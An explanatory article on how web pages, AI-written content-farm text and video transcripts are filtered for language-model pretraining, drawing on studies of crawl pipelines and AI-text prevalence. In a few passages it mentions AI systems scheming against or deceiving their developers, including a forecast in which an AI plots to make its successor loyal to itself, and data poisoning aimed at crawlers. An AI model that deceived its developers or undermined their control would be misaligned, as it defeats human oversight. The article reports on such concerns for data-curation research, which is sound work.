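# Filtering Low-Quality AI Speculation and Video Transcripts out of Pretraining Data

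## What the filters are meant to remove

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge from a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text on which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Most of that text comes from the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar et al., 2024) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, grows by three to five billion pages a month. Open corpora mostly start from this archive, and commercial developers use it too. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists it among the sources for Claude Opus 5, whose training text exceeds ten trillion tokens. Raw web pages make poor training material because many are duplicates, advertising or fragments of code. Developers therefore run them through a series of programs that discard some documents and score the rest.

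Pretraining corpora include text generated or edited by language models and transcripts of online videos, and both complicate this filtering. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24 percent of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. Some of the material from both sources is about AI, and some of that is careless, with invented breakthroughs and dated predictions that have no basis.

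Such text can damage a model's knowledge, because a model trained on false or empty claims may repeat them. It can also damage the model's self-conception, meaning what the model says and assumes about what it is and how an AI like it behaves. A model trained on many accounts of treacherous machines may behave like them when someone asks it to be an AI assistant.

### From web page to training token

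In this invented example, an ad-funded site publishes an article in March 2023 headed "No hospital will employ a radiologist by the end of 2025". A language model wrote the article, which is fluent and nine hundred words long. The page also contains menus, a cookie notice and links to forty similar articles.

What happens to the page depends less on the developer than one might expect. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing Common Crawl data, describes existing pipelines as largely similar in their core design. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually well documented because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, the code and the number of documents left after each step.

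First, a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, saves the HTML code that each site's server returns. The Olmo developers began with the 252.6 billion documents in 104 Common Crawl snapshots reaching to the end of 2024.

Text extraction removes a page's code and menus and leaves the article, but it can also lose information. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes another corpus built from Common Crawl, notes that Resiliparse, the extractor Olmo's developers used, does not reliably keep a page's publication date. Without the date, a reader of the radiologist article can't tell that its headline is a prediction from 2023, which anyone can now check, rather than a statement about hospitals today.

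Rule-based filters then remove whole documents based on features that take little compute to count. Olmo's rules drop pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that are very short or very long, pages with too many symbols or too few letters, and pages full of repetition or stock spam phrases. A small classifier identifies the language, and only English text stays. Many pipelines identify the language before applying the other rules. The radiologist article would pass all of these steps, which together removed 84.6 percent of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

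Deduplication then removed exact copies, which made up 67 percent of the remaining pool. A second pass found near-identical documents, such as one article posted on several domains with different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled version. A third removed long passages that recurred across the corpus, which left 9.7 billion documents. If a language model had reworded one article six times, all six versions might survive, because the near-duplicate test compares wording rather than meaning.

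Next, one classifier assigned each page to one of 24 topics, and another scored its quality by how closely it resembled a reference set of questions, answers and chat conversations. The developers ranked the pages within each topic by quality and split each ranking into twenty tiers, which gave 480 groups of text.

Mixing sets how much of each group of documents the model trains on. Albalak and colleagues describe data selection as a utility function, which assigns each document a number, and a selection mechanism, which converts that number into a count of copies. The count is zero or one in filtering but can be any whole number in mixing. To set the proportions, the Olmo developers trained many very small models on different blends and used the results to predict which blend would do best. The chosen blend raised the share of science, technology and software pages, so an article about AI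 that the classifier files under technology may appear more often in training. Within a topic, the best pages are repeated and the worst are removed. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40 percent is dropped and the top 5 percent appears seven times.

Finally, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. The finished mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. It drew on about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those that entered the pipeline.

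Commercial developers disclose much less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) lists "deduplication and classification" among its cleaning methods but gives no further detail.

### What each stage of training does

The model trains on that corpus during pretraining, the first and longest stage, when it learns language, facts and patterns of reasoning from general text. For Olmo 3, this stage and the two shorter ones that complete the base model used over 90 percent of the computing power.

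Midtraining continues pretraining's next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective mix of data. *OctoThinker* (2025), citing hearsay, traces the term to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024. It has no standard definition, according to Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes specialised data such as code, mathematics and instructions with ordinary pretraining text. The proportions vary. For Llama 3, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), Meta gave new datasets 30 percent of the weight and the default mix 70 percent.

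Olmo 3's midtraining mix held 100 billion tokens. More than half came from sources the developers label synthetic, meaning the text was generated for training, and about 22 percent came from high-scoring web pages. A page that reaches this stage makes up nearly sixty times as large a share of the data as it did in pretraining, so a filtering mistake here does more harm. After midtraining, the developers added a short training phase on long documents.

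The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant through example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for success at tasks. Anthropic says it aims for an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Web pages mainly affect the two earlier stages, which is where these filters operate.

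### Four properties of a document

People who complain about "AI junk" in training data may mean any of four things: who or what wrote a document (its origin), how well it is made (its workmanship), whether it is true, or whether it is about AI (its subject). These can vary independently, as some invented examples show.

| Document | Origin | Workmanship | Truth | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist article of 2023 | Language model | Fluent, orderly | False | AI |
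| Transcript of a forty-minute video in which a radiologist describes the scan-reading software at work | Person, through speech recognition | Rambling, unpunctuated | Accurate | AI |
| Tutorial on pivot tables, with every step tested | Language model | Careful | Accurate | Spreadsheets |
| Forum post: "AI kills us all by Christmas, wake up" | Person | Careless | Unsupported | AI |

A post announcing that AI will abolish death by Christmas would fill the last row equally well.

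Each family of filter measures one of these properties, or something close to it. Quality classifiers measure style and resemblance to a reference set by estimating how likely a document is to belong to that set. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) conclude that the quality this score captures is close to similarity of style or domain. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average score from a widely used "educational value" classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale that runs to 5.

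AI-text detectors estimate whether a text came from a model, which Visokay and colleagues define as a model having written or revised it, regardless of its quality. They treat the detectors' output as an imperfect indicator of this. Topic filters instead select text by subject. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built a blocklist to remove discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of other intelligent non-human beings from a corpus. It flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data.

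None of these filters, at any setting, would keep the two accurate documents in the table and remove the others. A quality classifier would probably keep the radiologist article and the tutorial, and drop the transcript and the forum post. A perfect detector would flag exactly the two documents that the classifier kept. A topic filter would remove everything except the tutorial.

None of these filters measures whether text is true. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds AI crawlers text and code containing deliberate errors. Human annotators found defects in 66.5 percent of the code samples they checked. A public code-filtering pipeline passed 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the checked samples that passed, 65.2 percent were defective,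 so filtering barely changed the share of defective code.

The share of prose that survived varied more, from 0.1 to 50.8 percent depending on the pipeline. A rule about how many words contain a letter caused most of the removals, and it removed genuine technical documentation even more often. Zhang and colleagues tested four public pipelines and no private ones, so some commercial developers may check more than this. Deliberate sabotage is also an unusual kind of error. Still, a filter that passes broken code because it is well formed has no evident way to stop well-written false forecasts.

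Predictions also can't be checked against their outcomes when they are published. Nobody could have marked the radiologist article false in March 2023, because the date it named had not arrived, but a reader could have judged whether it gave any grounds for its prediction. A workable definition of bad speculation therefore has to depend on the grounds given.

### Low-quality AI speculation

Low-quality AI speculation is text that makes claims or predictions about AI with little evidence, expertise or care, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic. Examples include a sales page that promises any firm a tenfold rise in output and a video that gives the month of human extinction without an argument. Such material can come from people or language models, and people were producing it long before language models did.

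Speculation is not a fault in itself. A forecaster who gives a probability, explains the reasoning and says what would change the estimate is doing serious work, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. A safety researcher who describes how a future model might deceive its developers is also speculating, but offers an argument that others can examine. A novel about a murderous computer makes no claim about real machines, and readers can judge it as fiction.

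People will disagree about what the filters should remove. The closest available measurement of such disagreement is for "slop", the popular word for low-quality text that seems machine-made. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) notes that human writing can strike readers as slop and that plenty of machine writing does not. In the study, three professional copy-editors judged the same news articles and question-answering passages. They agreed on whether a whole text was slop about as often as chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. Kappa runs low when one answer is uncommon, but a measure less sensitive to that problem reached only 0.21. The editors agreed much more on which passages within a text were at fault. This suggests that a filter might work better if it checked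 for particular failings, such as factual errors or a lack of content, instead of rating the text as a whole.

The two reasons for concern also lead to different choices about what to remove. A careful paper on deceptive AI is good for a model's knowledge because its claims are well grounded. But the way a text portrays AI may matter more for the model's self-conception than how well the text is argued. Tice and colleagues worry about discourse ranging from science fiction to technical research on AI systems that scheme against their developers. One text they drew on for their test questions was *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story in which an AI plots to make its successor loyal to itself. By the definition given here, *AI 2027* is serious forecasting and should stay in the corpus. A developer concerned mainly with self-conception might remove it, along with much of the safety literature,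 and keep unfounded but optimistic writing about friendly robots.

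## How content farms and AI-written pages reach web crawls

The radiologist article in the earlier example would have cost its publisher almost nothing. Companies pay human writers hundreds of dollars for a piece of web content, according to *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a May 2026 study by Graphite, a marketing firm that helps clients gain search traffic. A language model can write nine hundred words for a cent or two. If advertisers pay half a cent per visit, a $200 article needs 40,000 visits to break even, while a two-cent article needs four.

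Those sums favour content farms, which are sites that publish large volumes of cheap material to earn advertising money or search traffic. Many earn their income from programmatic advertising, in which software places adverts automatically. Advertising companies deliver them without regard to a site's quality, according to beSpacific's *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, which uses text from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

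NewsGuard also keeps a list of AI content farms. It includes a site if a substantial part of the content clearly comes from AI and there is strong evidence of little human oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in articles. iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* reported an early count of 49 sites, some of which published hundreds of articles a day. By March 2026 NewsGuard had identified 3,006, and the number was growing by 300 to 500 a month. Part of that growth may come from better searching, because the company now uses automated detection to find candidates.

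These sites often repackage old content as new, according to NewsGuard's *Watch Out*. An operator can automate this with a script that takes each story from another outlet's feed, sends it to a model with the same instruction to reword it, and posts the result under a new headline. The script can also work from a list of popular search terms.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) searched for websites that consist mostly of machine-written informational prose and examined how they make money. The largest group sharing one advertising account had 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow keyword, such as eggs, and credited every article to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. Another 32 sites carried no adverts and linked to sites that pay a Russian network for such links to raise their search rankings. Some operators had taken over old web addresses.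 CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

Content farms account for only part of the machine-written web. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive behind 79.6 percent of the machine-dominated sites, compared with 59.9 percent of other sites, but that count includes any business that sells a service. Many of the sites belonged to plumbers, heating contractors or clinics with an appointment form. The machine-dominated sites were also less likely to offer subscriptions or ask for donations (3.1 percent compared with 8.6 percent), which suggests that their owners depend on one-off visits and have less reason to win readers' trust.

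It is unclear how highly search engines still rank this material. He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to queries to Bing in 2025. For 43.8 percent of them, the first ten results included at least one machine-dominated site, and such sites ranked only slightly lower than others. Graphite, however, reports that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT. The two studies examined different search engines and counted different things, so both may be right.

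### AI as a subject for content farms

The same economics make AI an attractive subject for content farms. The audience is large. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, notes that around half of US adults use chatbots and 24 percent use them daily. New models and products appear constantly, which gives a rewriting script fresh material, and predictions about AI can be written without any reporting.

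These are reasons to expect many farms to cover AI, but there is little direct evidence that they do. NewsGuard's published criteria concern how a site produces its articles, regardless of subject. Its early description of the farms' topics listed politics, health, entertainment, finance and technology, but not AI.

The nearest measurement comes from newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 16.1 percent of science and technology articles as wholly or partly AI-generated, compared with 9.1 percent of all articles. At one chain, Boone Newsmedia, the science and technology figure was 67.7 percent. But that category is broad, covering topics from astronomy to telephones, and local newspapers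 that use AI differ from content farms. Weather reports had the highest rate of any topic, at 27.7 percent, so how easily a topic fits a template may matter more than public interest in it.

### Why crawlers collect these pages and deduplication keeps them

Crawlers follow links whether or not the pages are accurate or worth reading. A content farm that wants search traffic has to make its pages easy for a search engine's crawler to find and read, so it makes them public and links them to one another. This also makes them easy for Common Crawl to find and read. When a farm takes over an abandoned domain, old links from other sites still lead crawlers there.

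Some better material is harder to collect. Sites with paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented in Common Crawl, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology for its study. Common Crawl also saves pages without running their scripts, so it captures little of the text that a page assembles in the reader's browser. Visokay and colleagues note that Common Crawl has changed its crawling policy to combat link spam and that it skips link-farm domains with no outgoing links. That exclusion would miss the 32 sites in the link-selling group, because they sell outgoing links.

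Rule-based filters offer limited protection. Before looking for machine-written text, He and Govindan discarded every page that failed the quality rules of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. Every machine-written page in their results had therefore passed a filter built for training data, as well as a test for passages copied from elsewhere on the same site.

Deduplication across sites fails for a different reason. A common method cuts each document into overlapping runs of a few words and calculates the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in both. The headline "No hospital will employ a radiologist by the end of 2025" contains nine runs of three words. If a copyist changes "hospital" to "clinic", the two versions share seven of eleven distinct runs, a similarity of 0.64. In a full-length article, one changed word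 would leave the similarity close to 1, and the program would delete one of the copies. But if a model rewords the headline as "By the close of 2025, radiologists will have vanished from every hospital", the two versions share no run of three words, so their similarity is 0 even though they make the same claim.

A model can do this to a whole article for another cent or two. Developers can instead compare documents by meaning, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, but this takes more computing power. If they set the similarity threshold too loosely, they would also delete independent reports of the same event.

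Some evidence suggests that machine-written pages are more similar to one another in meaning than other pages are. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. AI-generated or AI-assisted pages had an average similarity of 0.070 to one another, compared with 0.053 for other pages, on a scale where 1 would mean identical meaning. The first figure is 33 percent higher, but both are low because most randomly chosen pages cover different topics. The result is consistent with a web that contains many paraphrases, but it doesn't show how many there are.

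### How much of the web contains machine-written text

The most thorough estimate comes from Visokay and colleagues, who sampled 5.1 million pages on about 506,000 domains from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026. Each page had at least 500 characters of main text. They ran two detectors on the pages and corrected for those the detectors wrongly flagged or missed. They estimate that 23.6 percent of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95 percent credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4.

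The estimate depends on how the detectors' accuracy changed as newer text appeared. Fifteen versions of the statistical model allowed for this change and for growth over time, and their estimates ranged from 22.3 to 24.2 percent. A version that held accuracy constant estimated 27.7 percent but fitted the data much worse.

The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, then by 8.1 points a year until August 2026. At those rates, the share would have been about 11 percent in January 2025, just after the last snapshot used in Olmo 3. Most of Olmo 3's snapshots are older. A developer relying on recent crawls today would start with far more machine-written text than the Olmo team did.

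AI text is also more common on less connected sites. Visokay and colleagues divided domains into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a domain higher when many well-linked domains link to it. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5 percent in the least central. The two least central tiers, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, accounted for 78.8 percent of the increase since December 2021. They also hold 70.5 percent of the pages, so their share of the increase is only slightly larger than their share of pages.

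AI-written pages are most common on commercial sites, at an estimated 29.5 percent of .com pages, compared with 14.6 percent for .org, 6.1 percent for .edu and 5.8 percent for .gov. Bestvater and colleagues found a similar order with lower figures. The Next Web (2026) interpreted the pattern as showing where writing is an expense rather than a site's purpose, which fits the economics of both content farms and small-business sites such as a plumber's.

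For an English-only corpus such as Olmo 3, the overall figure is probably too low. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 32.8 percent of pages only in English and 17.0 percent of pages with no English, though the second figure ranged from 13.3 to 18.4 percent across versions of their model. Pages of 300 words or more were about twice as likely to contain AI text as pages under 150 words. Since longer pages supply more tokens, pages with AI text may make up a larger share of tokens than of pages. The comparison by length assumes that the detectors catch AI text equally well in long and short pages, which may not be true.

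Other studies give figures from 9 to 50 percent:

| Study | What it counts | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All crawled pages with enough text, any language | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All crawled English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Crawled English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
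| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-generated | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first seen in 2026, mostly machine-written | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Russell and colleagues | New articles in US newspapers | Summer 2025 | 9.1% |

All of these are well below a forecast from Europol, the European Union's police agency. In 2022 it estimated that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

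### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread in estimates of the machine-written share comes from whether they count new pages or all pages. If an archive starts with 100 human-written pages and publishers add 20 pages a year, half of them machine-written, the machine-written share of new pages is 50 percent every year. The share of the whole archive is 8 percent after one year, 14 percent after two and 19 percent after three. A crawl resembles the whole archive because it collects pages from before ChatGPT as well as recent ones.

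This explains how Graphite can find a plateau while the overall share keeps rising. Graphite's figure for new articles has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025. Its previous edition, from October 2025, used one detector instead of averaging three, and its estimates were 3.3 points higher on average. But a constant share of new pages doesn't explain the acceleration. In the example, the archive's share rises by less each year, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that its growth sped up. The extra growth may come from pages that Graphite leaves out, such as shop and service pages, or from older pages that their owners have revised with a model. Publishers may also be producing more pages.

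Both estimates also depend on which pages were sampled. Graphite counted only articles with article schema markup, a hidden label that helps search engines identify a page. Publishers who add it are often seeking search traffic, so the sample may overrepresent sites with the most reason to use AI. Bestvater and colleagues based their 35 percent figure only on pages with a publication date in the code, which, as they acknowledge, are not a random sample of each crawl. Such pages make up 10 to 15 percent of each crawl.

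The studies also define AI text differently. Visokay and colleagues include human writing that a model has edited. Graphite counts an article only if most of it appears to be AI-generated or AI-assisted. He and Govindan classify whole sites from 15 pages each, and aim to exclude sites where people wrote the text and a model polished it. Their 20.9 percent is a lower bound because their inexpensive detector misses text from the newest models. In September 2026 it identified none of 67 sites that they had made with the current version of a commercial AI website builder. A commercial detector identified all 67, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for theirs.

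Among similar studies, the widest gap is between the Pew study, in which Bestvater and colleagues classed 10 percent of English pages as AI-written, and the study by Visokay and colleagues, who put the share at 32.8 percent. Both teams used Common Crawl pages from almost the same month and the open version of a detector called Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, without correcting for those it missed. They also ran it on all the text on a page, including menus, and kept short pages in the total. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their main detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent of English pages if they did the same. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's 10 percent, but the whole range is above 10 percent, so part of the gap remains unexplained. For developers who extract the main text and drop short pages, the higher figure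 is a better guide to what enters the pipeline.

All these figures measure whether AI wrote the text, and evidence on how that relates to accuracy is mixed. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's sample and its rate of false statements. In the newspaper audit, Russell and colleagues found that flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as others to contain hallucinated claims, which a model had made up. Both results can hold because newspapers check facts more carefully than most websites, so the difference in errors between AI-written and human-written articles is larger in newspapers.

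None of these studies measures how much of the web is low-quality speculation about AI, and existing figures cannot be combined to find out. The AI blocklist from Tice and colleagues flagged 9.30 percent of their data, and multiplying that by 23.6 percent suggests that about 2 percent of documents are both about AI and at least partly machine-written. But this calculation assumes that models write about AI no more often than people do, and it combines a corpus with a later crawl. The estimate also includes careful articles that a model only polished and excludes careless speculation that people wrote themselves. A direct measurement would require a random sample of pages about AI and readers who could agree on which claims had adequate grounds.

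## How video speech becomes training text

Corpora also include transcripts of online videos. A person or a program has to write down the speech, so a transcript can be wrong even when the speaker was right. For example, the radiologist in the earlier table described her scan-reading software accurately, but transcription errors could distort the version a model trains on.

Transcripts are a small part of the large English corpora that document them. According to *Dynaword* (2025), the open collection YouTube-Commons holds about 30 billion tokens, 70 percent of them English. The whole collection is about half a percent of the size of Olmo 3's training mix. The share can be much larger in languages with less written text online. In the Dutch corpus described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026), transcripts supply 6.2 billion of the 36.4 billion Dutch tokens.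 A program translated all of these transcripts from English or Spanish.

### Choosing the videos

Early collections relied on captions that already existed. The Pile, an open corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, includes a set called YouTube Subtitles. The set drew little public attention until the news outlet Proof News examined it in 2024. The captions came from 173,536 videos on more than 48,000 channels, including Khan Academy, MIT and the BBC, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants allegedly used thousands of YouTube videos for AI training*. Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic and Salesforce had apparently trained models on them. Willison, in *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI*, points out that the set held only captions and that researchers already knew the story, but some creators were deeply upset.

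Developers who rely on existing captions are limited to videos that have them. heise online's *AI companies used subtitles from thousands of YouTube videos for model training* reports a claim that OpenAI gained a head start by transcribing speech automatically instead.

Li, Takamichi and colleagues (2024) built *YODAS* for speech recognition, but developers who want text face the same problem of finding suitable videos. They searched YouTube for keywords taken from Wikipedia in many languages, limiting the results to captioned videos under a Creative Commons licence, which permits reuse. The search kept returning the same popular videos, so whenever the program found a suitable one, it also collected the rest of that channel. This method finds obscure videos quickly, but a single video from a content farm would bring in everything the farm had uploaded.

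YouTube-Commons also selects videos by licence. It holds transcripts of 2,063,066 videos that their uploaders had marked as free to reuse with attribution, according to *Common Corpus* (2025). Any uploader can choose that licence, so it doesn't indicate quality, and it isn't a reliable indicator of copyright status either. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) describes a project in which researchers set YouTube's search tool to return only Creative Commons videos. They later found no licence information in the metadata of about half of the videos, and they released only part of their data.

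Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, left YouTube-Commons out of their open corpus because they could not be confident that the licences came from the copyright holders. People often re-upload other people's work under a licence they have no right to give. The team instead picked more than 2,000 channels by hand that published original material with plenty of speech, and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos, over 470,000 hours. They did this mainly for legal reasons, but choosing the channels by hand probably also kept out many content farms.

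### Captions or a fresh transcript

The text of a video can come from the uploader's captions, YouTube's automatic captions or a speech recogniser that the developer runs. Uploaders' captions are the scarcest. The YODAS dataset has 86,400 hours of video with them and 335,845 hours with automatic ones. Some uploaders' captions describe the scene or note that music is playing instead of recording the speech.

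To compare uploaders' captions with automatic ones, Li and colleagues trained an English speech recogniser on 100,000 snippets with uploaders' captions and another on 100,000 with automatic captions. They measured character error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the number of characters in the correct text. The rate was 14.9 percent for the recogniser trained on uploaders' captions and 32.3 percent for the one trained on automatic captions. Missing characters account for the whole gap, at 7.5 and 26.6 percent respectively, while the rates of wrong characters were almost equal. This suggests that automatic captions fail mainly by leaving speech out. The evidence is indirect because the test measured errors in the recognisers' output rather than in the captions themselves. YouTube's captions may also have improved since the team collected them in 2023.

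Automatic captions also come in fragments. In YODAS, they average 34 characters and about three seconds. One complete caption is "if you're trying to do something in your". A developer has to remove the timings, join the fragments and decide whether to add punctuation.

Some recent projects avoid these problems by transcribing the audio again. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) states that YouTube-Commons relies on YouTube's default captions and that Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, should produce better transcripts. Kandpal and colleagues used Whisper for all their videos. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of online audio with matching transcripts (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). They left the punctuation and capitals in those transcripts, so Whisper learned to produce both.

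The older captions are still in use. The Dutch corpus that van Oort and colleagues released in 2026 takes its transcripts from YouTube-Commons. The team removed duplicates and as many markers such as "[music]" as they could, then machine-translated the text.

### What happens to one passage

In this invented clip from spring 2024, the radiologist talks to a host about OssaNet, a model that looks for broken bones in X-ray images. The host asks, "So OssaNet will replace you by 2025?", and only his rising voice marks it as a question. She replies, "That's what they said. It does not read wrists well. It missed this scaphoid fracture here," and points to a small bone on the screen. Music plays for ten seconds, then the host reads an advert for ScanCloud, "the AI that never misses".

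Two ways of transcribing the clip might produce these texts:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic captions, joined | so a sonnet will replace you by 2025 that's what they said it does read wrists well it missed this scaffold fracture here [music] this video comes to you from scan cloud the AI that never misses |
| Fresh transcript | So Osanet will replace you by 2025. That's what they said. It does not read wrists well. It missed this scaphoid fracture here. Thank you for watching. This video comes to you from ScanCloud, the AI that never misses. |

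The most damaging error in the captions is the missing "not", which reverses the radiologist's judgement. A program that restores punctuation could not fix this error. It might produce "It does read wrists well. It missed" or "It does read wrists. Well, it missed", and both are grammatical.

A speech recogniser tends to replace an unfamiliar word with a familiar one that sounds similar, which causes errors in names and technical terms. Videos about AI are especially prone to these errors because companies keep releasing models with new names that weren't in an older recogniser's training data. Whisper also uses its earlier output to interpret unclear audio, so a wrong name in the first minute can persist through the rest of the video.

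The fresh transcript is better, but the speech recogniser invented "Thank you for watching". Speech recognisers sometimes produce stock phrases over music or silence, perhaps because such phrases are common in the captions they were trained on. Radford and colleagues tried to prevent this in Whisper by including silent segments in its training data, marked as containing no speech. They also noticed that early versions of Whisper guessed speakers' names, almost always wrongly. Many of the training transcripts named the speaker, but the model received only thirty seconds of audio at a time, which was seldom enough to identify who was speaking.

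They stopped the guessing by briefly training Whisper on transcripts without speaker labels, so its ordinary output doesn't show who is talking. In both versions of the clip, the host's question has become a prediction that a model will replace radiologists by 2025. A reader could easily attribute it to the radiologist, who doubted it.

Anything on the screen is lost too. "This scaphoid fracture here" refers to an X-ray that the transcript doesn't contain. Notices that a video includes paid promotion or synthetic footage are also missing, because they appear beside or over the picture and aren't spoken. The advert, which makes a stronger claim about AI than the testimony, therefore follows it in the transcript without a notice.

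Translation can hide such mistakes. A program that translated the captions into Dutch would probably turn "a sonnet" into "een sonnet", which is correct Dutch but doesn't show that the speaker had named a piece of software. A language check on the text alone would miss the error. Li and colleagues had trouble identifying the language of even the original captions. Many videos had captions in several languages, and language-identification tools did little to help the team choose between them. The team left those videos without text, which accounts for most of the 144,174 uncaptioned hours in YODAS.

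### Checks designed for transcripts

The easiest check is to look for signs that a machine made the transcript. Radford and colleagues did this because a recogniser trained on other recognisers' output learns to imitate its style, which they call "transcript-ese". Many older systems produced text without capitals or difficult punctuation, so they discarded transcripts entirely in upper or lower case and looked for other signs, such as a complete absence of commas. The captions in the example would probably be caught by their lack of commas, but not by the case rule, because "AI" is capitalised. These rules date from 2022 and would miss most transcripts made by Whisper itself, which uses capitals and commas.

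A second group of checks compares the text with the audio. Radford and colleagues used one program to identify the spoken language and another to identify the written one. If the two differed, they removed the pair from the speech-recognition data, which catches many translated captions. They kept those mismatched pairs that had English text as translation examples. They also trained a first version of Whisper, calculated its error rate on each source of data, and inspected large sources with high error rates by hand. They found incomplete transcripts, text that did not line up with the speech, and machine-made captions that the earlier rules had missed.

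Li and colleagues scored each caption by how well it matched its audio. An acoustic model estimates which characters a speaker is producing at each moment. A program uses those estimates to calculate the probability P of the whole caption, adding up the probabilities of every way of spacing its characters along the recording. The score is the loss, −log P, so a lower score means a better match. Captions that describe the scene instead of transcribing the speech get high scores. Among automatic captions, many of the worst scores came from long stretches of music or background noise.

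As Li and colleagues lowered the maximum accepted score from 16 to 2, recognisers trained on the remaining captions improved steadily. Lowering it to 1 raised the error rate from 14.7 to 14.8 percent. They suggest that this stricter limit favoured short captions and removed longer, richer ones.

*ufakzeka-kulak* (2026), which describes a Turkish speech recogniser, shows how elaborate these checks have become. Its developers never train on automatic captions. They transcribe every recording with Whisper and compare the result with the subtitle, if there is one. The comparison uses word error rate:

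(substituted words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the reference text

If the rate is 0.2 or less, they keep the subtitle. Otherwise they use the Whisper transcript, but only if a recogniser from another company produces nearly the same text, with a character error rate of at most 0.10. This last condition removed 1,134.62 hours of audio.

Two recognisers from different companies are unlikely to produce the same false phrase during silence, so this method should catch many such phrases. It is less likely to catch small errors that change the meaning. If a subtitle omitted the "not" from "It does not read wrists well", it would differ from a correct transcript by one word in six, a rate of 0.17, and would pass. In a longer passage, the same omission would hardly affect the rate.

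Most of these checks come from people who build speech recognisers, whose needs differ from those of language-model developers. A recogniser has to learn which sounds go with which words, so a caption that summarises the speech is useless for training it, though a language model might learn well from the same caption. A match between text and audio also doesn't show that the speaker knew the subject. Unfounded predictions in a clear voice will align better with their transcript than the speech of an expert mumbling in a noisy hospital, and a synthetic voice reading a script should align best of all.

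### Web rules and spoken text

Filtering rules that developers wrote for web pages can delete entire transcripts. C4, a web corpus that Google researchers created in 2019, keeps only lines that end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. The rule removes menus and button labels, but it would also delete every caption fragment in the YODAS sample. If a developer joined the fragments first, the radiologist's interview would become one long line with no punctuation mark at the end, which the rule would also delete.

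The narration of a scripted video consists of complete sentences, which a recogniser such as Whisper can punctuate easily. If a language model wrote the script, the uploader can also supply it as captions, and the text would then enter the corpus exactly as the model wrote it. Under YODAS's scheme, it would count as uploader-supplied captions, the kind that Li and colleagues recommend. Preferring these captions to automatic ones may therefore raise the share of machine-written text.

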